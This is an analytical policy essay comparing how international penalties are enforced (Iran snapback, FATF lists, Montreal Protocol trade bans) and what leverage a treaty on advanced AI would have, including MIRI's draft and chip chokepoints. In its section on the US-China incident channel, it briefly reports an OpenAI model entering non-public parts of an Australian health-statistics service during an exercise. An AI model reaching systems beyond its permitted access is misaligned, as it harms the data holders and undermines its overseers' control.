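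France, Germany and Britain (the E3) clearly did qualify, but they waited. France's representative told the Council that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. For six years, neither a veto nor a hesitant partner prevented the E3 from acting. They presumably thought threatening snapback was more useful than triggering it, since they could use it only once. Iran had also warned, as the resolution records, that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.

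The E3 had to choose because the resolution, and with it the right to snapback, would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. Allowing for the 30-day process, they had to act by about 17 September. Russia was also due to chair the Council in October. Earlier, the E3 could wait and still use snapback later, but now waiting would have meant losing it permanently.

In July, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, they offered to extend the deadline once if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. They judged that Iran did not take the offer seriously, and on 28 August they sent the notice. Their joint statement put the uranium stockpile at over nine "significant quantities", each roughly the material for one nuclear weapon.

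On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, and on 29 September the EU restored both the UN measures and its own (CDE Almería, *Council reimposes restrictive measures to Iran*). Under the Council's normal procedure, new sanctions would have needed nine votes, exactly the number cast against relief, and a Russian or Chinese veto would have blocked them.

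### What snapback has done since

Russia and China promised in 2015 to respect the mechanism, but when it worked against their wishes they declared its use invalid. The day after the E3 sent the notice, Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) disputed it. Russia argued that the E3 had broken the deal themselves. Russia and China both hold that all UN sanctions on Iran ended on 18 October 2025. Most Council members disagree, and Britain insists the measures remain "binding on every Member State", according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

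*China and Russia Reject Snapback Sanctions*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, lists the United States, Japan and Turkey among the states enforcing the restored sanctions on Iran. It also quotes the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as saying that there were no restrictions on cooperation with Iran. According to a VOA editorial, the US government has since accused Russia of breaching one of the restored resolutions by giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026.

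China and Russia could not veto the sanctions, but they could still block much of the work that supports them. The restored sanctions committee agrees on its reports by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the two governments opposed updates to the committee's sanctions list and rejected the candidates for its panel of experts. They also refused to include the committee in the yearly allocation of chairs. Because members treat the chairs as a package, the dispute left every Council sanctions committee without a chair, the longest such gap since records began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

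The panel's mandate lasted only a year, and renewing it took an ordinary vote. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026)). The drafters of 2015 had made the sanctions return automatically but had not done the same for the monitoring. The United States is now seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). The Associated Press mentions as a possible model the team that several governments set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of North Korea.

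The restored measures probably have a modest economic effect. CFR, an American think tank, describes them as more about security than economics. They include an arms embargo, limits on nuclear and missile technology, and a right to inspect cargo, which no one in particular has to use. China buys about 90% of Iran's oil exports. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, put China's purchases at over 1.5 million barrels a day and expected them to continue, though at a bigger discount.

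Snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance either. Iran still denies inspectors access to key sites, and in September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The effect of the sanctions can't be isolated because of the Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 and the war that began in February 2026. The clause worked as its drafters intended at the vote, but Russia and China, which trade heavily with Iran, could still ignore the result.

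### Letting banks apply the pressure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies much less on what governments do after a decision. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later began to target terrorist financing too. It has about 40 members, and over 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone.

The FATF process starts with a scheduled peer review, so no government has to single out an offender. Officials from other countries check whether a country's laws meet the FATF's recommendations and whether they work in practice. A country with poor enough results usually gets about a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF's members can put it on the "grey list" with an action plan that sets a deadline for each step. The country stays on the list until the FATF confirms it has completed the plan.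 The "black list" is for the worst cases, and members apply stricter checks or countermeasures to the countries on it. In October 2022 the FATF added Myanmar to the black list, which already included North Korea and Iran.

Banks and investors apply most of the remaining pressure. Many banks check dealings with grey-listed countries more strictly, even though the FATF does not ask them to, because their own regulators may punish them for handling dirty money. In 2012, for example, HSBC agreed to pay American authorities about $1.9 billion over money-laundering and sanctions failures. Unlike a government deciding whether to join others in imposing sanctions, a bank that drops a risky customer protects itself whatever other banks do.

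Estimates of how much this costs a listed country differ. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In a 2016 study using SWIFT data, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found up to 10% fewer payments into listed countries, but no fall in payments out. A 2017 study by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general stigma from blacklisting.

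Countries that enter the list often have other problems that deter investors, so the largest figure may include the effects of those problems. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct for this by using an algorithm to choose the control variables, but it could choose only from variables they had measured. Governments work hard to leave the list, which makes the direction of the effect easier to believe than its size. Pakistan, which was on the list from 2018 to 2022, changed its laws, and its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism.

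Pakistan also had supporters in the FATF. The organisation decides by consensus, but press reports in 2018 said that it took three objectors to block a listing. China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections to listing Pakistan, which left only Turkey opposed. This rule makes it easier to act than the EU's unanimity requirement for sanctions, but it still protects a country with enough powerful partners.

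The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had never suspended a member before. Ukraine repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on its black list, but the members had not agreed to this by the end of 2025. Several large members, including China and India, had their own reasons to keep trading with Russia. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Russia had warned India and other countries that a listing could harm defence and energy projects.

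There was also a technical objection to listing Russia. The FATF's lists are meant to reflect how well countries control dirty money, and Russia had done fairly well in its last review, in 2019. Listing it for invading a neighbour would have made the lists look political, which might have made them less effective against other countries. In December 2025 the European Commission moved to add Russia to the EU's separate list of high-risk countries, a step that does not need the consent of China or India.

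### Trade rules written in before anyone broke them

The Montreal Protocol penalizes countries that stay outside it. Article 4 of the 1987 text required members to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members by 1990, within a year of the treaty taking effect. A ban on exports to non-members followed in 1993. Members also agreed on a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols, that they would stop importing from non-members.

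The ban applies automatically to any country that is not a party, and party status is a matter of public record. Members therefore do not have to vote on whether a particular outsider deserves punishment. An outsider can escape the ban without joining only if a meeting of the parties determines that it is fully complying with the limits, so the burden of proof is on the outsider.

The parties have rarely needed to apply the bans because most countries that traded in these goods joined. South Korea, which exported electronics and cars, had planned to expand its production of the chemicals but joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, yet it followed the limits to protect its exports. China and India joined at about the same time, but in 1990 the parties had also created a fund to pay developing countries for switching away from the chemicals. The fund and the trade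 threat came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their joining.

The protocol's threat of trade restrictions works better on outsiders than on members who cheat. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the parties had agreed to phase out by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. A study led by Matthew Rigby the next year traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China. China then tightened its inspections, and emissions fell again without any trade restrictions. Scientific measurement and embarrassment led China to act, much as Chayes and Chayes would have predicted, though it also had little to gain from defending small firms that broke its own law.

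Members reused the design for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a newer group of chemicals that warm the climate. It bans trade in them with non-members from 2033, which gives governments many years to join before the ban takes effect.

### The limits attached to automatic rules

Governments seldom give up control over a penalty without limiting it. EU duties expire after five years unless a review renews them, and they may not exceed the dumping or subsidy the Commission found. Snapback had an end date, and under Resolution 2231 the nuclear deal sets no precedent for other states. FATF members can still refuse a listing. Each limit lets a government estimate the worst the rule could do to it, which probably made the rule easier to accept.

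Governments may accept automatic rules only when the stakes are low, and if so, copying the rule would not help with a harder problem. Snapback is evidence against this, because Russia and China accepted it on a matter of nuclear weapons, but it has also had the weakest implementation. Duties are implemented better partly because the governments imposing them gain from doing so, as Barrett argued of the ozone bans. An EU duty protects European factories even if Beijing never changes its subsidies, whereas an arms embargo on Iran gives Russia no such benefit.

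| Tool | Who can start it | If nobody acts after that | Who pays | How fast it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties | European producers or the Commission | The duty takes effect | European buyers, and exporters hit by retaliation | Final duties within 13 or 14 months |
| Snapback on Iran | Any state in the nuclear deal, until October 2025 | The old sanctions return | Iran, and firms that stop trading with it | 30 days from the notice, which came six years after the first breaches |
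| FATF grey list | A scheduled peer review | A listed country stays on the list | The listed country, through its banks and investors | Usually a year or more from a poor review |
| Montreal Protocol trade bans | Nobody, since the treaty sets the dates | The ban applies to every non-member | Non-members, and members that lose sales to them | A year after entry into force for imports |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | The Commission, and then the Council by qualified majority | There is no finding and no countermeasure | Member states hit by retaliation | About 15 months at the normal limits, and never used |

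## What an agreement on advanced AI would enforce, and with what leverage

EU duties and snapback each attach a known penalty to a known rule, but as of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how capable an AI system a government or company may build. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals instead with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. So far there are only some early diplomacy between the United States and China and a few agreements that researchers have drafted.

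### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing work on the most capable models, and wanted China to take part. By then, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

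The two leaders had already agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the first session within the eighth round of trade talks, held in the United States in September. The two sides are therefore discussing AI safety alongside tariffs and farm purchases, and either could seek to trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

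At the end of Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though some experts thought the working-level contacts were important.

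*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official statements, which are almost identical. China expected the next exchange "in November 2026", and the White House expected it "by November 2026". The White House calls the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The draft treaties use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a system far more capable than any human.

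According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary did not list these topics. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

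The incident channel is the most concrete result, but neither government has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents count or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The article also describes an incident that would test any alert threshold. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, Washington would probably want to know, but the public statements don't oblige Beijing to report it.

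It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date, and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared since. Bessent had said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the exchange.

The main result from Shenzhen was an understanding about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only major military operations, which would leave out a great deal, including most uses of drones. The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called for the technology to stay under human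 control, but it described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nine days later neither side had explained how the understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding goes further than the 2024 one between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

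Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Xi's position commits China to little as long as Washington rejects global rules, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept inspectors.

None of this gives either state anything to enforce. A state can breach a dialogue only by not turning up, and the military pledge doesn't define involvement or provide a way to check it. The research proposals instead start with a rule that an inspector could test.

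### A ban with two superpowers in charge

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes full articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building one until the dangers are under control, which could take decades.

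The proposed agreement's main rule is a cap on training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. No one could use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) on a training run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) both exceeded the main cap.

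A second rule would make the cap harder to evade. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a hidden cluster just under the limit would have to run nonstop for about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

The draft's third rule, which is the most intrusive, restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. After four years at that pace, a run of little more than 10^22 would match what now takes 10^24, and the cap would do much less to limit ability. Verifying the restriction would involve auditors inside some organisations, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, because a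 few people with ordinary computers can do such work.

The draft counts any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would have to show how much computation a run used, but not why. This avoids the need to prove intent, which is a problem for the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

Two bodies would run the agreement. A technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the rules. An Executive Council would oversee it, initially with only the United States and China as members, and both would have to agree on any step the council took.

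| Decision | Who takes it | What the United States or China could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | Refuse |
| Tighten a threshold in an emergency | The head of the technical body | End the change after 30 days by withholding approval |
| Inspect a suspected site | The Council, by consensus | Block it |
| Find a violation and call for sanctions | The Council | Block it, if the consensus rule applies |
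| Take "protective actions" against a violator | Any member state | Act without the other's consent |
| Review a protective action afterwards | The Council | Block a finding against itself, if the consensus rule applies |

Under Article XI, a member can raise a concern about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the Council can take up the case. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions. Each government would still decide for itself whether to impose sanctions.

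Article XII would let any member take protective actions on credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate for a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

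Together, these rules make it harder to put joint pressure on a superpower than to attack it. If Washington believed that China was hiding a large training run, Beijing could refuse an inspection and, presumably, prevent a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could still impose its own sanctions or bomb the site. If it bombed the site, China would have to keep the promise not to retaliate just after losing a data centre. Russia and China dropped their promise to respect snapback, which was much easier to keep, as soon as it worked against them.

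MIRI's draft limits the power of an accused state less than the institutions it borrows from. Its Council is modeled on the board of the IAEA, but that board has 35 members and can outvote a suspect, as it did when it referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Its surprise inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft replaces that rule with a requirement that both superpowers approve.

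They did this because neither country would be likely to sign a treaty that let others order inspectors into its most secret facilities. The draft leaves both free to check on each other with satellites and spies. In practice, this makes it a bilateral arms-control treaty with additional members. Under the missile treaties of the Cold War, each side could respond to cheating by rebuilding its own weapons. The equivalent here would be to resume training advanced AI, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a state that did so would also endanger itself.

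The draft looks much stronger against countries other than the United States and China. The two superpowers would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and together could press almost any other government. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

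### A coalition without the superpowers

Another proposal assumes that neither superpower will take part at first. It is meant for middle powers, which cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one on their own. Members would adopt a verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft, then use trade to pressure all other states to join.

From the start, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix in advance the penalty for crossing each red line, so that members act together. In extreme cases, members could treat an outsider's research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

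The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU has very roughly 18% of world GDP and 5% of the population, and India about 4% and 18%, so the two together would meet the threshold. The threshold solves part of the problem of getting states to join, because no government has to confront a superpower until enough others have signed. It also resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, which applied to outsiders without a vote on each one.

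But the threshold is based on size, so a coalition could meet it and still lack leverage over AI. The EU and India could activate the agreement without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and the target could keep buying advanced chips. The costs would also fall differently than they did under the ozone bans, which protected members' own industries. A ban on American AI services might benefit a European competitor, but it would hurt every firm that relied on them.

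Acting in unison is also meant to spread retaliation across all members. It would spread the blame, but a target could still choose where to retaliate, as China did when it chose brandy and pork. Even with fixed penalties, someone must decide whether a red line has been crossed, and members that fear retaliation could hesitate at that step instead. The drafters say that timing is critical. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, it may accept even complete isolation for a while to gain a permanent advantage.

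### Pausing on evidence, or withholding chips

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Its director, Otto Barten, described the treaty in *Time* in 2024 and developed it with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in 2025. Training above a set amount of compute would be allowed but audited. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

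This proposal would be easier to sign than MIRI's draft, because a government that doubts the danger gives up little unless the auditors find that danger. But the auditors' finding would be harder to make. Counting operations is close to the arithmetic of an anti-dumping case, whereas judging that a model is nearly out of control is more like judging that a trade restriction is coercion. The institutes also belong to governments, so an American or Chinese institute could defend its own country's companies. The proposal is much clearer about who would order a pause than about what would happen to a government that let a company ignore one.

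The Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in Belfield's paper comparing chips with nuclear goods, is built around a trade penalty. An international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Chip exporters would enforce this restriction. A country outside the agreement could end the restriction by adopting the rules, much as South Korea ended its exposure to the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining the protocol.

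This penalty would matter less to a state that makes enough of its own chips, as China aims to, or that has already bought what it needs, since an import ban does not switch off installed chips. Refusing a certificate would also be a finding, so the agency would face the same pressure as it would over any other finding. It would be easier to refuse a small importer than the United States, which designs most of the chips in question.

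Much of the technical work on AI agreements leaves out penalties. The 2024 survey of verification methods by Akash Wasil and colleagues, for instance, examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. Studying detection separately is sensible up to a point, because governments cannot fairly punish what they cannot detect. But as Scher and colleagues write, "methods for detecting covert violations of the agreement do not prevent overt violations", and a state that expects no response may not bother to hide its violations.

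### Who holds the chokepoints

Apart from force, most of the pressure in these proposals would come from withholding something that AI developers need. Six steps in the supply chain matter most. The table lists the states that could act under their own law and the main companies in each.

| Step | Main companies | States with direct authority | Law they would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei | United States; China | US Export Control Reform Act; Chinese Export Control Law |
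| Lithography | ASML; Nikon, Canon | Netherlands; Japan | EU dual-use regulation and Dutch national rules; Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung; Intel; SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea; United States; China | Foreign Trade Acts of Taiwan and of South Korea; the US and Chinese laws above |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | South Korea's Foreign Trade Act; the US law above |
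| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba | United States; China; states that host data centres | The US law, through the November 2026 rule on remote access; the Chinese law; the host's own licensing rules |
| Access to models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; DeepSeek, Alibaba | United States; China | The US law, with a rule for models; the Chinese law and China's list of restricted technologies |

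The United States has direct authority at every step except lithography, where it has leverage over ASML because the company's machines use American parts and technology. Its rules on foreign-made products also reach the other steps. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. South Korean firms make most of this memory. Scher and colleagues list eleven main makers of AI hardware, counting Google's chip division. Five are American, two Chinese, two South Korean, one Taiwanese and one Dutch.

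The chokepoint in the last row is the weakest. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring export licenses for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A government can order a company to close foreign accounts, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep using the model. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models.

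Export-control laws also serve narrower purposes than an AI treaty would. They mostly let governments act for national security or to meet international commitments. The Dutch government could probably use them to refuse a machine to a country that had broken an AI treaty. It would find it harder to justify refusing an American customer unless the treaty required it, since the rules have so far treated the United States as a close ally.

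### When the accused hold the leverage

The United States and China train most of the models that would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so they would be the most likely violators in the early years. They also hold most of the chokepoints. The other members' options would depend heavily on which state they accused.

| Accused | Who could withhold something it needs | What would hold them back |
|---|---|---|
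| United States | Taiwan (chips), South Korea (memory), the Netherlands (lithography), China (rare earths) | The first three depend on American military protection and technology |
| China | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | They already withhold the most advanced goods, and China can withhold rare earths |
| Any other state | All of the above, if the two superpowers agree | Little, unless a superpower protects it |

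The United States is in principle vulnerable to a supply cutoff, because most of the AI chips its companies design are made in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea. But Taiwan could hardly stop shipping chips to the country it relies on to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea also relies on American troops. In the joining rule, r would include their own security, which no solidarity fund could repay. China is the only state in that row that doesn't need American protection, but Washington would dismiss a Chinese accusation as an attempt to slow a rival, even if it was true.

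China depends on more suppliers, but those suppliers have already used much of their leverage. ASML has never sold China its most advanced machines, and the best chip China may buy from Nvidia is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, a threat to stop H200 sales would put little pressure on Beijing. The suppliers could still threaten to stop servicing equipment or to cut off older machines, which China does want.

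An agreement deters a breach only if complying brings a benefit that the violator would lose. If the United States kept restricting chip exports to China whether or not China complied, Beijing would have little to lose by breaking the rules. Washington would have to relax some controls in return for compliance and be ready to reimpose them after a breach. Bessent has instead called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

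Other states don't need to use leverage if the violator is a company and its own government wants it stopped. The US government could use its own courts and police to halt a training run in Texas, as China used its inspectors against the small firms that were releasing CFC-11. Enforcement is harder when a government approves of the breach or runs the project itself.

A third country would be easier to pressure, at least while it depended on imported chips. A Gulf state with large data centres relies on American designs, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, and if Washington and Beijing agreed to cut it off, it would have almost nowhere else to buy. But a superpower that was secretly using those data centres for its own training would have the same reason to protect the host country as to hide a project at home.

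## Does the record of unused tools carry over to AI?

Cutting off a Gulf state's supply of AI chips would be fairly easy if Washington and Beijing both wanted to do it. An agreement on advanced AI would also have to work when they disagreed, and the European record gives reasons to doubt that it would. A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. States tend not to use a collective tool when its costs fall unevenly, the target is likely to retaliate, and each use needs a fresh vote.
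2. An agreement on advanced AI would rely on collective tools of this kind.
3. Uneven costs, fear of retaliation and the need for a vote would be at least as serious for AI as they have been for trade and sanctions.
4. States would therefore often leave the agreement's penalties unused, and the parties would expect this when they decided whether to comply.

All four statements are open to serious objections, and some of the objections partly succeed.

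### A record drawn from hard cases

Much of the evidence that collective tools go unused comes from disputes that drew attention because governments were arguing. Few researchers study uncontested duties or renewals. Overall, states often do apply pressure. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the 1,412 cases in the TIES dataset, and the EU has adopted 21 sanctions packages against Russia, although each one needed unanimity. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument may look worse than it is because its likely targets so far have been China and the United States.

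This objection defeats any general claim about how often collective tools fail, but it is weaker against comparisons within a single dispute. The split vote that let the duties on Chinese electric cars take effect would not have been enough for a finding of coercion. China was the target and could retaliate under either voting rule, so the difficulty of the case does not explain the difference in outcome. But the comparison probably overstates the gap, because some governments that abstained might have voted yes if abstaining had blocked the duties.

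A record of hard cases is the right one to consult because the most important cases under an AI agreement would also be hard. The European record would give little reason to expect inaction if a company in a small country without powerful friends broke the rules, but few small countries can train the most advanced models. A dangerous breach would more likely involve a large state, or a country that a large state wanted to protect.

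### The threat to resume racing

The United States and China might not need a collective tool against each other. If one cheated, the other could resume training large models without a vote or a partner. With only two parties, neither could leave the punishment to someone else. Their truce over rare earths and the affiliates rule already works this way, since each government's suspension depends on the other's.

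Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied threats like this during the Cold War. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The next year he turned the argument into an essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts that the essay distinguished restorative measures, which return the parties to where they would have been without the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than that.

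Iklé expected restorative measures to deter poorly, because a violator gains if nobody notices and only returns to where it started if caught.

A threat to resume racing is restorative, but it is stronger than Iklé's phrase suggests. A state caught cheating is "even" only compared with having no agreement, and it loses whatever the agreement was worth to it. Suppose mutual compliance is worth 10 to each side, a renewed race is worth 4 and undetected cheating is worth 14. If the other side detects cheating half the time, cheating is worth 9 on average, so a state would do better to comply. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 40%.

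The threat of a renewed race is weaker if one side expects to win it. If that side values a renewed race at 9 instead of 4, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 80%. Washington may be in this position, since Trump has said he wants to preserve the American lead. A violator would also have a head start from the months before anyone noticed, so racing would be more attractive to it than before the agreement.

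Iklé's answer was that the injured states should threaten to do more than restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement. They had to show they would make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking fiercer military competition. For AI, this would mean training larger models, and training them faster, than they would have without an agreement. The governments most convinced that such models are dangerous would find it hardest to make that threat believable.

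Keeping the threat available also has a drawback, because a state that wants to be able to resume quickly has to keep its chips, and the same chips would let it cheat quickly. Scher and colleagues considered this problem in their draft agreement. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips running under inspection so that people could keep using today's AI.

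The pessimist's claim that an AI agreement would rely on collective tools is therefore only partly right. An agreement between the two superpowers could rest on a decision that each government takes alone, at least while both value the agreement more than the race. This doesn't work against third countries, because American companies training larger models would not stop anyone else from doing so.

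### Catastrophic stakes

A government might accept far greater losses to prevent a catastrophe than to help Lithuania. Under the joining rule, a state with a 1 in 50 chance of being decisive and costs of 3 takes part only if it would gain more than 150 from success. Winning a trade dispute would not be worth that much to a bystander, but preventing the destruction of humanity might be.

Governments will accept larger losses when a danger becomes obvious. EU governments agreed to fairly modest economic sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but accepted much larger losses after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that durable AI governance may similarly emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly do governments more political harm than working together.

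An AI agreement might also avoid a problem that Roberts saw in arms control, where cheating usually threatens only some of the parties. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, every government would have a reason to stop it.

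But governments act on the dangers they believe in, and they disagree about the danger from AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Governments are even more divided. According to a Politico report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", while 22 countries have signed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety.

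These differences in belief matter as much as the size of the catastrophe. Suppose two governments agree on how bad it would be, but one thinks a breach raises its probability by ten percentage points and the other by a tenth of a point. The first government then gains a hundred times as much from stopping the breach. The violator is probably sceptical of the danger too, because a government that thought the project was likely to kill its own people would have little reason to start it. The violator may also persuade other governments that it has the project under control.

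High stakes can also make punishment riskier. Countries that impose sanctions on a state close to superintelligence have to consider what it could do to them a year later. Some might prefer to stay on good terms with the likely winner.

### Few suppliers of chips

The small number of chip suppliers is a stronger objection to the claim that collective leverage would be at least as hard to use over AI as over trade. A finding under the Anti-Coercion Instrument needs 15 governments, so a small state's vote is seldom decisive. An embargo on advanced AI chips needs perhaps five governments, and several of them could each defeat it alone. Taiwan and South Korea would each almost certainly be decisive, so neither could rely on others to enforce the embargo without it. Free riding, the most general explanation for unused leverage, would therefore matter much less.

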